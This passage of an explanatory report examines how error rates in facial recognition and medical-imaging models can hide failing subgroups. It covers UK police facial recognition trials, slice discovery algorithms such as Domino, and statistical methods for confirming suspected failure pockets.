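The Home Office and police argue that the algorithm's bias does not determine who becomes a suspect. A trained operator examines the candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. Officers must also look for other evidence before acting. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance. According to Wilding and Boffey, documents from the police chiefs' council show that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

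Reviewers can reduce the harm. Suppose 1,000 searches for Black women who are not enrolled produce 99 false positives, and an operator wrongly accepts 10% of them, leaving about ten. If the investigating officer independently makes the same mistake 10% of the time, about one remains. But both people see the same pair of similar faces, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the officer is fooled whenever the operator is, the second review removes none of the ten.

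Review also leaves the ratio between groups unchanged if reviewers reject the same share of false matches in each group. Review could increase the ratio, because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own. The laboratory did not test the reviewers.

A match is also weaker evidence for some groups than for others. Suppose one in ten of the people police search for is in the database, and the error rates are those measured at a threshold of 0.80. In 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for White women, the system would return the right person about 99 times in each group. It would return only a stranger about 89 times for Black women and about once for White women. An officer who treated every match as correct would therefore be wrong 47% of the time for Black women and 1% of the time for White women.

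In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported that some officers trusted matches from retrospective facial recognition searches too much. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the findings from the Guardian. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate investigative action.

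The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred photos and photos containing several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings undermine the assurance that review always prevents the bias from affecting an investigation, but they do not establish how often review fails. Even a small failure rate could affect many people, because police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

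The lack of reported wrongful arrests is limited reassurance, because officers can question someone or search their home without arresting them. A person may also never learn that a face search led police to them. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that police were not logging their use of the technology. Without logs, nobody can later trace a mistaken investigation to the match that started it.

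A week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. The watchdog could test human review by adding searches with known answers to operators' normal work. Some of these searches should return a lookalike but not the person sought. The share of lookalikes that operators accept as matches, recorded separately for each demographic group, would show how much of the algorithm's bias remains after human review.

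## Finding failure pockets that nobody has labelled

The National Physical Laboratory could measure the false positive rate for Black women because it had recorded each volunteer's sex and ethnicity. Often nobody has recorded the property that a failing group shares, so evaluators have to find the group before they can measure its error rate. Much of the research on this problem comes from medical imaging, where a single diagnosis can cover cases that look different and vary greatly in urgency.

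### A collapsed-lung detector and the chest drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. The images came from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays that used one label for all collapsed lungs. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A collapsed lung is usually harmless once treated but can be fatal if left untreated.

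A radiologist on the team went through the collapsed-lung cases in the test set and marked which ones had a drain.

| Collapsed-lung cases | AUC | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model was therefore much worse at detecting the patients who still needed treatment. The overall AUC gave little hint of this, because 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test had a drain. (A weighted average of the two lower rows would be about 0.91, so the researchers may have calculated the three figures on different sets of images.)

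Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, where a labelled class contains important subgroups that the labels do not distinguish. They found it in other tasks too. A hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, those in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13% of the cases but accounted for about seven of the 12 misses. They linked such pockets to rare subgroups, unreliable labels, subtle visual signs, and the model's reliance on misleading cues such as a drain.

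### Splitting the data by recorded properties

The simplest way to search is to calculate the error rate for each group already recorded in the test data, such as each age group, sex, hospital or camera, and then for combinations of these. Experts can also list important subgroups in advance and label the test data accordingly, which is how the researchers found the weakness on cervical fractures.

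As more properties are combined, the number of groups grows quickly and each group gets smaller. Twenty yes-or-no properties define 40 groups when taken one at a time, 760 in pairs and 9,120 in threes. If three unrelated properties each occur in 10% of cases, only about ten cases in a test of 10,000 have all three. Some of these small groups will have high error rates by chance, so the evaluator must correct for the number of comparisons.

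Even when error rates really differ between groups, the trait that defines the groups may not be the cause. If a hospital's older patients have more of the diseases that a model finds difficult, the model will make more errors on older patients even if age itself has no effect. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels.

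Recorded properties and expert-written lists cannot reveal a pocket that nobody thought to define, and a new treatment or disease can make such a list outdated.

### Reading the failures

An evaluator can instead start from the errors and guess what they have in common. The radiologist discovered the chest-drain problem by noticing that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. Labelling drains in both the successes and the failures then allowed a comparison of performance with and without them. NIST inspected failed face searches but did not label the successful ones, so it could not calculate a miss rate for injured faces.

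This method needs no list of subgroups, but it depends on somebody recognising the pattern. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out that putting all the errors into one group is trivial. The hard part is finding a property they share. A rare pocket may contribute only two or three errors among hundreds, too few for most people to notice.

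Language models can now help guess where a system might fail. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to list conditions that might cause errors in software that locates objects in photographs, based on general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition, and the method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected very distant cars, because errors showed no consistent trend with fit.

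The researchers compared the method's results with 21 failing groups defined by experts. The method proposed 102 groups, which together covered 90% of the experts' list, and 74% of them were relevant to an expert group. HiBug2, an earlier method that tries combinations of descriptive tags, proposed 3,666 groups, which covered 71% of the list, and only 36% of them were relevant. Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" cannot express that a person is in front of the bicycle.

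Two features of the test make these figures better than an evaluator should expect in practice. A language model, not a person, judged which groups were relevant. The researchers also replaced every error outside the expert groups with the correct answer, so the data contained no scattered errors to interfere with the search.

### Clustering the inputs

The third route is to group similar inputs automatically and then check which groups have high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version on the collapsed-lung cases. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the images by the feature vectors that the classifier had calculated for them. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the clusters would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. However, the same method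 barely separated the known subgroups in X-rays of bones and joints.

Algorithms that search for coherent groups with high error are known as slice discovery methods. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed one that many later papers use for comparison. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A network trained on pairs of images and captions converts each test image into a feature vector. It converts text into vectors of the same kind, so a photo of a snowy road ends up close to the words "snowy road".
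2. **Cluster.** A mixture model sorts the images into groups using three pieces of information about each one: its feature vector, its true label and the classifier's prediction.
3. **Describe.** The software averages the vectors in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose vector best matches what remains.

The second step distinguishes Domino from ordinary clustering. Let z_i be the feature vector of image i, y_i its true label, ŷ_i the prediction and S_j the event that an image belongs to group j. Domino chooses the groups that maximise

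Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) P(z_i | S_j) [P(y_i | S_j) P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

The software starts with provisional groups and calculates the probability that each image belongs to each group. It then updates every group's typical vector, labels and predictions, and repeats both steps until the groups stabilise. The evaluator chooses γ. If γ is zero, only the feature vectors matter, and a group may mix successes and failures. If γ is very large, the algorithm separates correct answers from each type of error, and the images in a group may have nothing else in common.

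Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting included at least one known group on which a model did badly because the group was rare, had many wrong labels or lacked a cue that the model relied on. Domino identified the known group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the group's correct name first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

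Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the groups the researchers knew were there. Simply sorting images by label and prediction worked better than Domino for groups that lacked a misleading cue. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security, and advise them to keep running standard evaluations on accurately labelled test data.

### Newer algorithms

Several recent methods do better than Domino on benchmarks. The usual measure is precision at 10, the share of a discovered group's ten top-ranked images that belong to the known failing group.

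| Test | Domino | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | 36% | 47% (manifold compactness) |
| Rare group | 53% | 61% (manifold compactness) |
| Wrong labels | 52% | 61% (manifold compactness) |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 62% | 83% (CB-SLICE) |
| Faces with unusual combinations of traits | 64% | 84% (CB-SLICE) |
| Cats outdoors and dogs indoors | 86% | 91% (CB-SLICE) |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 41% | 100% (CB-SLICE) |

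The first three rows come from Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. Their algorithm links each image to its nearest neighbours in a feature space and then looks for a set of images that have high errors and many links to one another. If l_i is the size of the model's error on image i, and q_ij is 1 when image j is one of image i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, it chooses a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each image to maximise

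Σ_i w_i l_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij

The weights may add up to no more than a chosen share of the dataset, and λ controls how much the links matter. Because the method needs only the size of each error, it also works for tasks other than classification. It showed that a model was worse at locating pedestrians and traffic lights at night in photographs taken from moving cars. The researchers saw no obvious pattern when they looked at a random selection of the images with the largest errors.

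*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) uses a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "lake background" or "medium size", and then chooses a class from them. It identifies the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and groups the errors by their scores on those concepts. In the digit test, it found an error that the researchers had not planted, in which the model misread some right-hand 3s as 2s and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. CB-SLICE draws its explanation from the classifier's own calculations, whereas Domino relies on a separate network to describe a group. But CB-SLICE works only with classifiers built this way, and it cannot name a cause that is missing from the list of concepts.

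Benchmark scores depend heavily on the test data. On the bird photographs, Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 100% for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues report 53% with an ordinary neural network. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues searched images in which most birds appeared on their usual background, so the failing groups were rare. An evaluator looking for an unknown pocket will often face this harder version of the task.

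*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) adds medical reports and recorded image details to Domino's inputs. When the model failed on side-view X-rays because it had seen too few of them in training, precision rose from 62% with images alone to 91% with only the recorded details, which included the angle of view. When the training labels were wrong, however, more than half of the runs that used only those details produced no valid group. Results improved when the failing group made up 30% of the test instead of 20%.

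Many pockets that matter are far smaller than 20%. In a random test of 2,000 of the hypothetical agency's searches, about ten would be for people with very old photos, and one or two of those would miss. That is too few for any clustering method to find the pocket.

#### Real medical images

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared groups found by a version of Domino with groups split by recorded properties. On chest X-rays, the model was less than 60% accurate on some of the groups Domino found, and around 90% accurate on most of them. Splitting by the 20 recorded properties, which included age, sex and other diseases, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

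On images of skin lesions, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. The clustering used the classifier's predictions, so it could have grouped lesions that the classifier had called malignant. Most such lesions will be benign when cancer is rare, and a classifier that called every lesion in this group malignant would be right only 2% of the time. The low accuracy may therefore partly reflect the rarity of cancer, although the discovered groups did tend to share visible features such as colour and size.

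#### Segmentation

Other medical software outlines organs or tumours in scans, a task called segmentation. Developers usually score it by how closely the software's outline overlaps with an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. *Whole-Slice Misses Escape Round-Trip Filtering and Volumetric Dice* (2026) reports that one model tended either to outline the spleen well in a cross-section of a scan or to miss it almost completely. About 25% of the cross-sections scored below 0.1, and fewer than 2% scored between 0.1 and 0.5.

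A score for the whole organ hides this pattern. Suppose software misses 20% of a spleen. The overall score is 0.89 whether the software trims a little from every cross-section or misses a fifth of them entirely. If the evaluator scores each cross-section separately and averages the results, the first case still scores 0.89 but the second scores 0.80.

Developers have also adapted slice discovery to find groups of images that segmentation models handle badly. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found coherent groups of errors in two models trained on driving scenes. *SEG4SEG* (Weng, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on medical scans with four artificial kinds of failure and two real ones, and concluded that it can identify systematic errors.

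#### Signals that a network discards

Clustering can reveal a failure pocket only if the feature vectors contain the property that causes the failures. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that they often do not. Training encourages a network to ignore nuisance variation, such as differences in sharpness or noise between X-ray machines. If blur hides the signs of disease, the network may give a sick patient's image almost the same vector as a healthy patient's. A clustering algorithm would then group the misclassified image with correctly classified images of healthy patients.

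Domino's results partly support this argument. When Eyuboglu and colleagues clustered photographs using the tested classifier's own feature vectors, precision was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with vectors from separately trained networks. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, presumably because a classifier has to represent a cue to use it.

Halimi and colleagues instead clustered images by how much of each consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail. In a test on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the worst cluster had an AUC of 0.645. Splits by age, sex and angle of view gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863.

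The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the worst group appears to be the one formed by merging all the clusters with fewer than ten images, so its members may share little except being unusual. Such merged groups did worse than average in seven of nine tests on unfamiliar datasets but better in the other two. The researchers compared their method with two detectors of unusual images, but not with slice discovery methods that cluster feature vectors. Their results are good evidence that image properties missing from the records can matter, but not that their method finds these properties better than Domino does.

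### From a cluster to a correct explanation

A discovered group is useful only if somebody can work out what it represents. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 images and described the kind of image on which the model seemed to fail. The researchers then found other images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general.

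| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The students therefore seem to have benefited from Domino, but more than a quarter of their descriptions were still wrong. The evidence is limited to one model and five kinds of object, and the researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching images for the rest. The unchecked descriptions may have concerned rare conditions, which are the hardest to investigate.

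Three students looked at each set of images, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets that the algorithms had produced. Surprisingly, descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct (60%) than descriptions for the two algorithms overall (61%).

Suppose a model misses 30% of all trains, including 60 of the 200 photographed at night. An algorithm that searches for similar-looking errors might select 15 of those 60. A reviewer would describe the set as "trains at night", but the model is no worse at night than at other times. The set looks convincing because it leaves out the 140 night-time trains that the model found.

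Later papers on new algorithms mostly report precision at 10, which cannot detect this mistake. A high score shows that an algorithm can recover a group already known to be failing, but not that people will correctly interpret a group nobody knew about.

### Changing one factor at a time

Evaluators can test a suspected cause more directly by changing it and keeping everything else the same, as NIST did with digital masks and Mansouri did with pasted backgrounds. They can then compare each altered image with its original, so differences between people or cameras cannot explain the result.

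Suppose an evaluator digitally removes the drains from 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the model then misses 150 cases it had detected and detects ten it had missed. Its miss rate has risen by 14 percentage points on images of the same patients, so the drains clearly affect its answers.

Bissoto and colleagues tested their search method on chest X-rays they had altered. They added a hospital tag to some images and bright vertical lines to others, and trained a classifier on data in which both marks were more common among patients with an enlarged heart. They then added the marks to test images regardless of diagnosis. Comparing accuracy only between images with and without the lines missed a much larger difference involving the tag. The search method found groups whose accuracy reflected that difference, without using labels for either mark.

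CB-SLICE changes a factor inside the classifier instead of editing the image. For example, it can switch the concept "medium size" on or off while holding the other concepts fixed, then measure how much the answer changes. This helped explain why the classifier misclassified some landbirds as waterbirds. The errors occurred when a landbird was over water and the classifier also wrongly classified it as medium-sized, because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. A watery background alone was not enough, since the classifier still got about 80% of landbirds over water right.

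Sometimes an evaluator cannot edit the factor convincingly but can balance it across the groups being compared. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes a collapsed-lung classifier that gave higher scores to images with chest drains, whether or not the patient had the disease. To check whether drains also explained a performance gap between men and women, the researchers compared the sexes again on test data in which drains were equally common in both. If the gap narrows in such a test, drains probably account for part of it. Balancing is weaker evidence than editing, because patients with and without drains may differ in other ways.

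Edited images can look unrealistic, and they can also contain traces of the editing that a model reacts to. Changing one factor at a time also misses failures that occur only when factors combine, such as in a dark photo of a turned head. With ten factors and three settings for each, an evaluator can test every one-factor change to a normal image with 20 edited images, but there are 59,049 possible combinations of settings.

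### Conditions missing from the test data

All these searches depend on correct labels. If a label is wrong in the same way as the model's answer, the evaluator counts a failure as a success. In the bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the original labels marked only 60% of degenerative joint disease cases as abnormal. A model that classified the other 40% as normal would appear correct, and no search based on its recorded errors would find the problem.

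A test can't reveal errors on a condition that never appears in its data, as with children in NIST's mugshots. Rare conditions can be absent by chance. If one case in 10,000 has the condition, a random sample of 5,000 cases has about a 61% chance of containing none.

A larger sample from the same source helps with rare conditions but not with conditions that the source excludes. An evaluator can look for excluded conditions in complaints, accident reports and records of rejected inputs, or create examples by editing images. Language models can also suggest conditions that the data lacks, but somebody still has to collect examples. One suggestion from Zhang and colleagues' method was that detectors might miss cars largely hidden by trees, but the test photographs contained too few such cars to settle the question.

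## Testing whether a suspected pocket is real

Slice discovery and error inspection produce suspected failure pockets. An evaluator who tests them can miss a real pocket, because a small sample may contain no failures even when the system often fails on that group, or accept a false one, because a search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance.

### What zero failures can show

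Suppose a system fails on a share p of a group's cases. If the cases are independent, the probability that n of them include no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, because any higher failure rate would make a clean test even less likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

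p ≈ 3/n

If a test has no failures, the true failure rate is probably no higher than 3 divided by the number of cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1% for a test of 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. If the test does contain failures, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

The 300 cases must all come from the suspected group. If the group makes up 0.1% of all cases, an evaluator who samples at random needs about 300,000 cases to get them. The sample may also contain a failure even when the group's failure rate is acceptable. At a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, 300 cases have a 78% chance of including at least one failure.

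Detecting a severe pocket takes far fewer cases. If a system fails on 15% of a group, as with the hypothetical agency's old photos, a sample of 20 cases has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. A small sample can therefore reveal a severe pocket, but it can't show that a group has no pocket.

Repeated tests of the same people weaken the bound. In its test on street video, the National Physical Laboratory recorded no false alerts at thresholds of 61 or above in 3,988 passes by 401 volunteers. Sixty Black women made about 600 of those passes. If the passes were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the false alert rate for Black women of 0.5% with the test's watchlist of 180,000 photos, or about 0.05% with a more realistic 18,000. The lower figure is half the limit of one in 1,000 suggested by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England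 and Wales.

But false alerts tend to recur for the same person. The laboratory's figures imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. At a threshold of 40, which produced enough false alerts to estimate the effect, the 600 passes gave only as much information as about 180 independent ones. With 180 passes, the bound for a watchlist of 18,000 rises to about 0.17%, above the College's limit. The true rate is probably much lower, since raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alerts, but the absence of false alerts alone does not establish this.

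A clean result also applies only to the conditions tested, and this test used a watchlist of police custody photos. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by an Essex Police superintendent, describes a false alert in August 2025 that scored 75.46, far above 61. The watchlist photo was a side view of a missing child.

### Sampling more of the group

An evaluator who knows which cases belong to a small group can choose to test more of them. In the hypothetical agency, 0.5% of searches involve very old photos, and the system misses 15% of those and 0.025% of the rest. The table compares two ways of choosing 10,000 searches for a test.

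| | Random sample | Half from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with old photos | 50 | 5,000 |
| Standard error of their miss rate | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Standard error of the overall miss rate | 0.032 percentage points | 0.022 percentage points |

The second, targeted sample has a raw miss rate of about 7.5% because old photos make up a much larger share of it than of real searches. To recover the true average, the evaluator weights each group's measured rate by its real share of searches: 0.005 × 15% + 0.995 × 0.025% = 0.1%. In this example, the targeted sample also measures the average more precisely than the first, because most misses come from old photos.

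The result depends on knowing the real shares. If old photos made up 1% of searches, the average would be about 0.17%. The extra cases must also be typical of the group. If five thousand old photos all came from one police station, the errors could be due more to that station's camera than to ageing.

Targeted sampling is harder when nobody has recorded the property that defines the suspected pocket. An evaluator can use software to pick out likely cases and have people check them, but should also have people check some of the cases the software passed over. Otherwise the test may include only the most obvious cases, such as faces with large bandages, and miss those with slight swelling.

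### Hundreds of pockets that are not there

Twenty yes-or-no attributes, combined up to three at a time, define 9,920 slices. If the system works equally well on all of them and the evaluator tests each at the 5% significance level, about 500 will look significantly different by chance. Many slices share members, so false findings tend to cluster. An unlucky run of errors among older women might also show up among older women with glasses and older women photographed indoors, and so look like a consistent pattern.

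The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each of the 9,920 slices at 0.05/9,920, or about 0.000005, keeps the chance of at least one false finding to 5% or less, because that chance cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests.

The test can detect a severe pocket even at this strict limit. Suppose the agency's random sample includes 50 searches with old photos. If the test compares their miss rate with the average of 0.1%, a single miss is significant without the correction, but four are needed with it. At the true rate of 15%, four or more misses would occur in about 95% of such samples. But if the true rate were 1%, still ten times the average, the test would find the pocket in fewer than 1 in 500 samples.

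When follow-up tests require few resources, evaluators can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. They rank the m results from smallest p-value to largest, find the last one whose p-value is at most 0.05 × rank/m, and report every result up to and including that one.

The next step is to test the reported slices on fresh data. If 500 false pockets are retested at the 5% level, about 25 will pass. An evaluator who retests only the ten most serious pockets can test each at the 0.5% level, which limits the chance of confirming any false pocket to 5%. The fresh data should come from new people, because new photos of the same people may repeat the same unlucky errors.

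The evaluator must also define the group before looking at the new results. In the waterbird experiments, Mansouri settled the rule for choosing a group after pilot runs, then trained the classifier five more times. Each time, Mansouri froze the model and the chosen group before scoring the pictures with swapped backgrounds. In all five runs, the rule selected waterbirds on water backgrounds, so the drop in accuracy on land backgrounds did not come from picking the worst result afterwards.

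Correcting for multiple tests also makes real differences easier to miss, as the National Physical Laboratory noted when it left the correction out of its street-video report. At a threshold of 40, the laboratory ran four tests on how often the system found people and four on false alerts. Bonferroni's correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. All four differences in false alerts would still be significant, with p-values of 0.003 or less, but the difference between ethnic groups in how often the system found people would not, with a p-value of 0.043.

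### The Essex Police trials

Essex Police has used Corsight's live facial recognition software since August 2024, at a threshold of 55. It commissioned two studies of the software, and their results appeared to conflict on whether the system recognised Black people more often than others.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge conducted the first study, which Jennings says took place in February 2025 and used 188 actors. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the actors walked past police cameras during a live deployment in Chelmsford. The second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, used recorded video. The Cambridge hit rate in the table comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

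| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People | 188 actors | 401 volunteers |
| Setting | Live cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Video from London and Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| People on the watchlist found, threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black people found more often than White people by | about 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

#### How both results can stand

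Both studies found a difference in the same direction. The laboratory's standard errors give a 95% interval of about −1 to 7 percentage points for its difference, so the result is compatible with no difference and with a fairly large one. The Cambridge estimate is also uncertain. If it was only just significant, its interval ran from slightly above zero to about 20 points. A true difference of 5 points would fit both results.

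The laboratory's results at a threshold of 40 show that statistical significance depends on more than the size of a gap. The difference between Black and White volunteers was 3.2 points at both 40 and 55, but the variation between ethnic groups was significant at 40 and not at 55. The system found nearly everyone at the lower threshold, so hit rates varied less from person to person and the laboratory could measure them more precisely.

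The different overall hit rates may also explain why the Cambridge gap was larger. Suppose the scores of genuine matches follow a bell curve, and Black people's scores average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than White people's. If the system finds about half of all people, many scores lie close to the threshold, and the shift produces a gap of 10 points. If it finds 89%, fewer scores lie close to the threshold, and the gap shrinks to about 5 points. With the laboratory's standard errors, a direct comparison would detect a 5-point gap only about 60% of the time.

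More Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the day with the highest hit rate, so part of the laboratory's 3.2-point figure may reflect that day's location or weather. Comparing Black and White volunteers within each day would remove much of this effect. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would take about 1,700 volunteers.

Neither explanation accounts for why the system found 89% of people in one study and only 51% in the other. Sunny weather and same-day enrolment photos made the laboratory's test relatively easy, which may be part of the reason. The two studies also used different cameras. In December 2025 the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised Essex Police not to ignore either study and to ask the two teams together why their results differed. For a buyer, the difference in overall detection rates is at least as important as the demographic gap, because the system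 could miss about one wanted person in ten or about one in two.

#### False alerts

The evidence on false alerts is weaker but points to a different harm. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. According to the Cambridge report, this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

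In the laboratory's study, differences in false alerts between demographic groups were significant at thresholds of 50 and below, and Black women had the highest rate. At 55, the differences were no longer significant, partly because only three people triggered a false alert, too few for any realistic difference to be significant.

This is a problem for the procedure Essex Police (2026) published in April, under which officers normally set the threshold at or above the value where no bias is detected. A smaller test detects less bias, so it would allow a lower threshold.

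#### The pause and the force's explanation

Essex Police stopped deploying live facial recognition after 26 August 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the public learned of the pause the following March, when the Information Commissioner's Office published an audit of the force. The reasons given for the pause differ. Jennings writes that the force stopped on 26 August to investigate three false alerts in nine days, but also lists a pause among the force's responses to the Cambridge study.

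In May 2026, Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* reported that the force had paused its use of the technology after receiving the Cambridge study, while it investigated the findings and waited for the laboratory's results. Corsight told the force that it had since reduced the disparity. The force also consulted Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, who advised against setting the threshold below 50 except in exceptional cases, or above 55, which would miss more offenders. The force concluded that a threshold of 55 was equitable and that its earlier deployments showed no disparity in alerts, interventions or arrests.

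Taylor also considered a threshold of 51, which would find 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, and thought the gain might not be worthwhile. The 0.23% figure appears to come from the test with 180,000 photos. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000, so the increase there would be closer to one false alert per 39,000 faces. Essex Police notes that the Cambridge researchers had suggested a threshold below 55. That would find more people, but the laboratory's results give little reason to expect it to narrow the gap between Black and White people.

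Essex Police's check of its earlier deployments cannot resolve the dispute about who gets missed. The force told the Data Ethics Committee in November 2025 that it could not determine whom the algorithm had missed. If the system found 60 of the 100 Black people on a watchlist and 50 of the 100 White people, officers could treat all 110 the same way and the gap in detection rates would still not show.

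The same limitation applies to results since deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement of 353,000 scanned faces without a false match. The rule of three puts the false alert rate at no more than about one in 118,000, if the scans are independent. The result does not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Repeating the Cambridge trial with the updated software would measure those misses directly.

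### Guarantees for every group at once

The Essex studies compared a few groups that the researchers chose in advance. Theorists have asked whether an evaluator can instead check every group that a given set of attributes can define. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a positive result to all Black men and White women and to nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, half of each race and half of each sex get a positive result, so the classifier looks perfectly fair when race and sex are checked separately.

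Kearns and colleagues consider a large collection of groups, such as all those defined by combinations of attributes. Their guarantee limits each group's share of cases multiplied by the difference between its error rate and the average:

share × |group error − average error| ≤ γ

Small groups therefore get weaker protection. Old-photo searches make up 0.5% of the agency's searches and have a miss rate 14.9 points above the average. Multiplying the two gives about 0.07 percentage points, so an audit with γ set at 0.1 points would pass the system despite its 15% miss rate on these searches.

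*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) offers a different guarantee, for systems that predict probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it assigns a 20% risk have the outcome. Multicalibration requires this to be approximately true within every group in the collection above a minimum size. A multicalibrated predictor of search failures would give the old-photo searches an average risk close to 15%. This would alert the agency to the problem, but the system would still miss as many people.

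The training method looks for a group whose average prediction is wrong, corrects the predictions for that group and repeats. Correcting a gap of Δ in a group with share s reduces the mean squared error by sΔ². If the predictor starts by giving everybody a probability of 50%, the mean squared error starts at 0.25, and it cannot fall below zero. If every corrected group has a share of at least 1% and a gap of at least 10 points, the process ends within 0.25/(0.01 × 0.1²) = 2,500 corrections. The full method also makes separate corrections for people in the same group who receive different predictions.

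The number of cases needed per group grows slowly as the number of groups increases. The table applies Bonferroni's correction to the rule of three and shows how many failure-free cases each group needs for an evaluator to put an upper bound of 1% on all the groups' failure rates at once.

| Groups checked | Number of groups | Cases needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 1 | 300 |
| 20 attributes, up to three at a time | 9,920 | 1,200 |
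| 20 attributes, any combination | 3.5 billion | 2,500 |
| 100 attributes, any combination | 5 × 10^47 | 11,000 |

The same case can count towards many groups, but it would still take about 2.5 million random cases to get 2,500 from a group that makes up 0.1% of them. If any set of people can count as a group, no amount of data is enough, because one such set is everyone the system failed.

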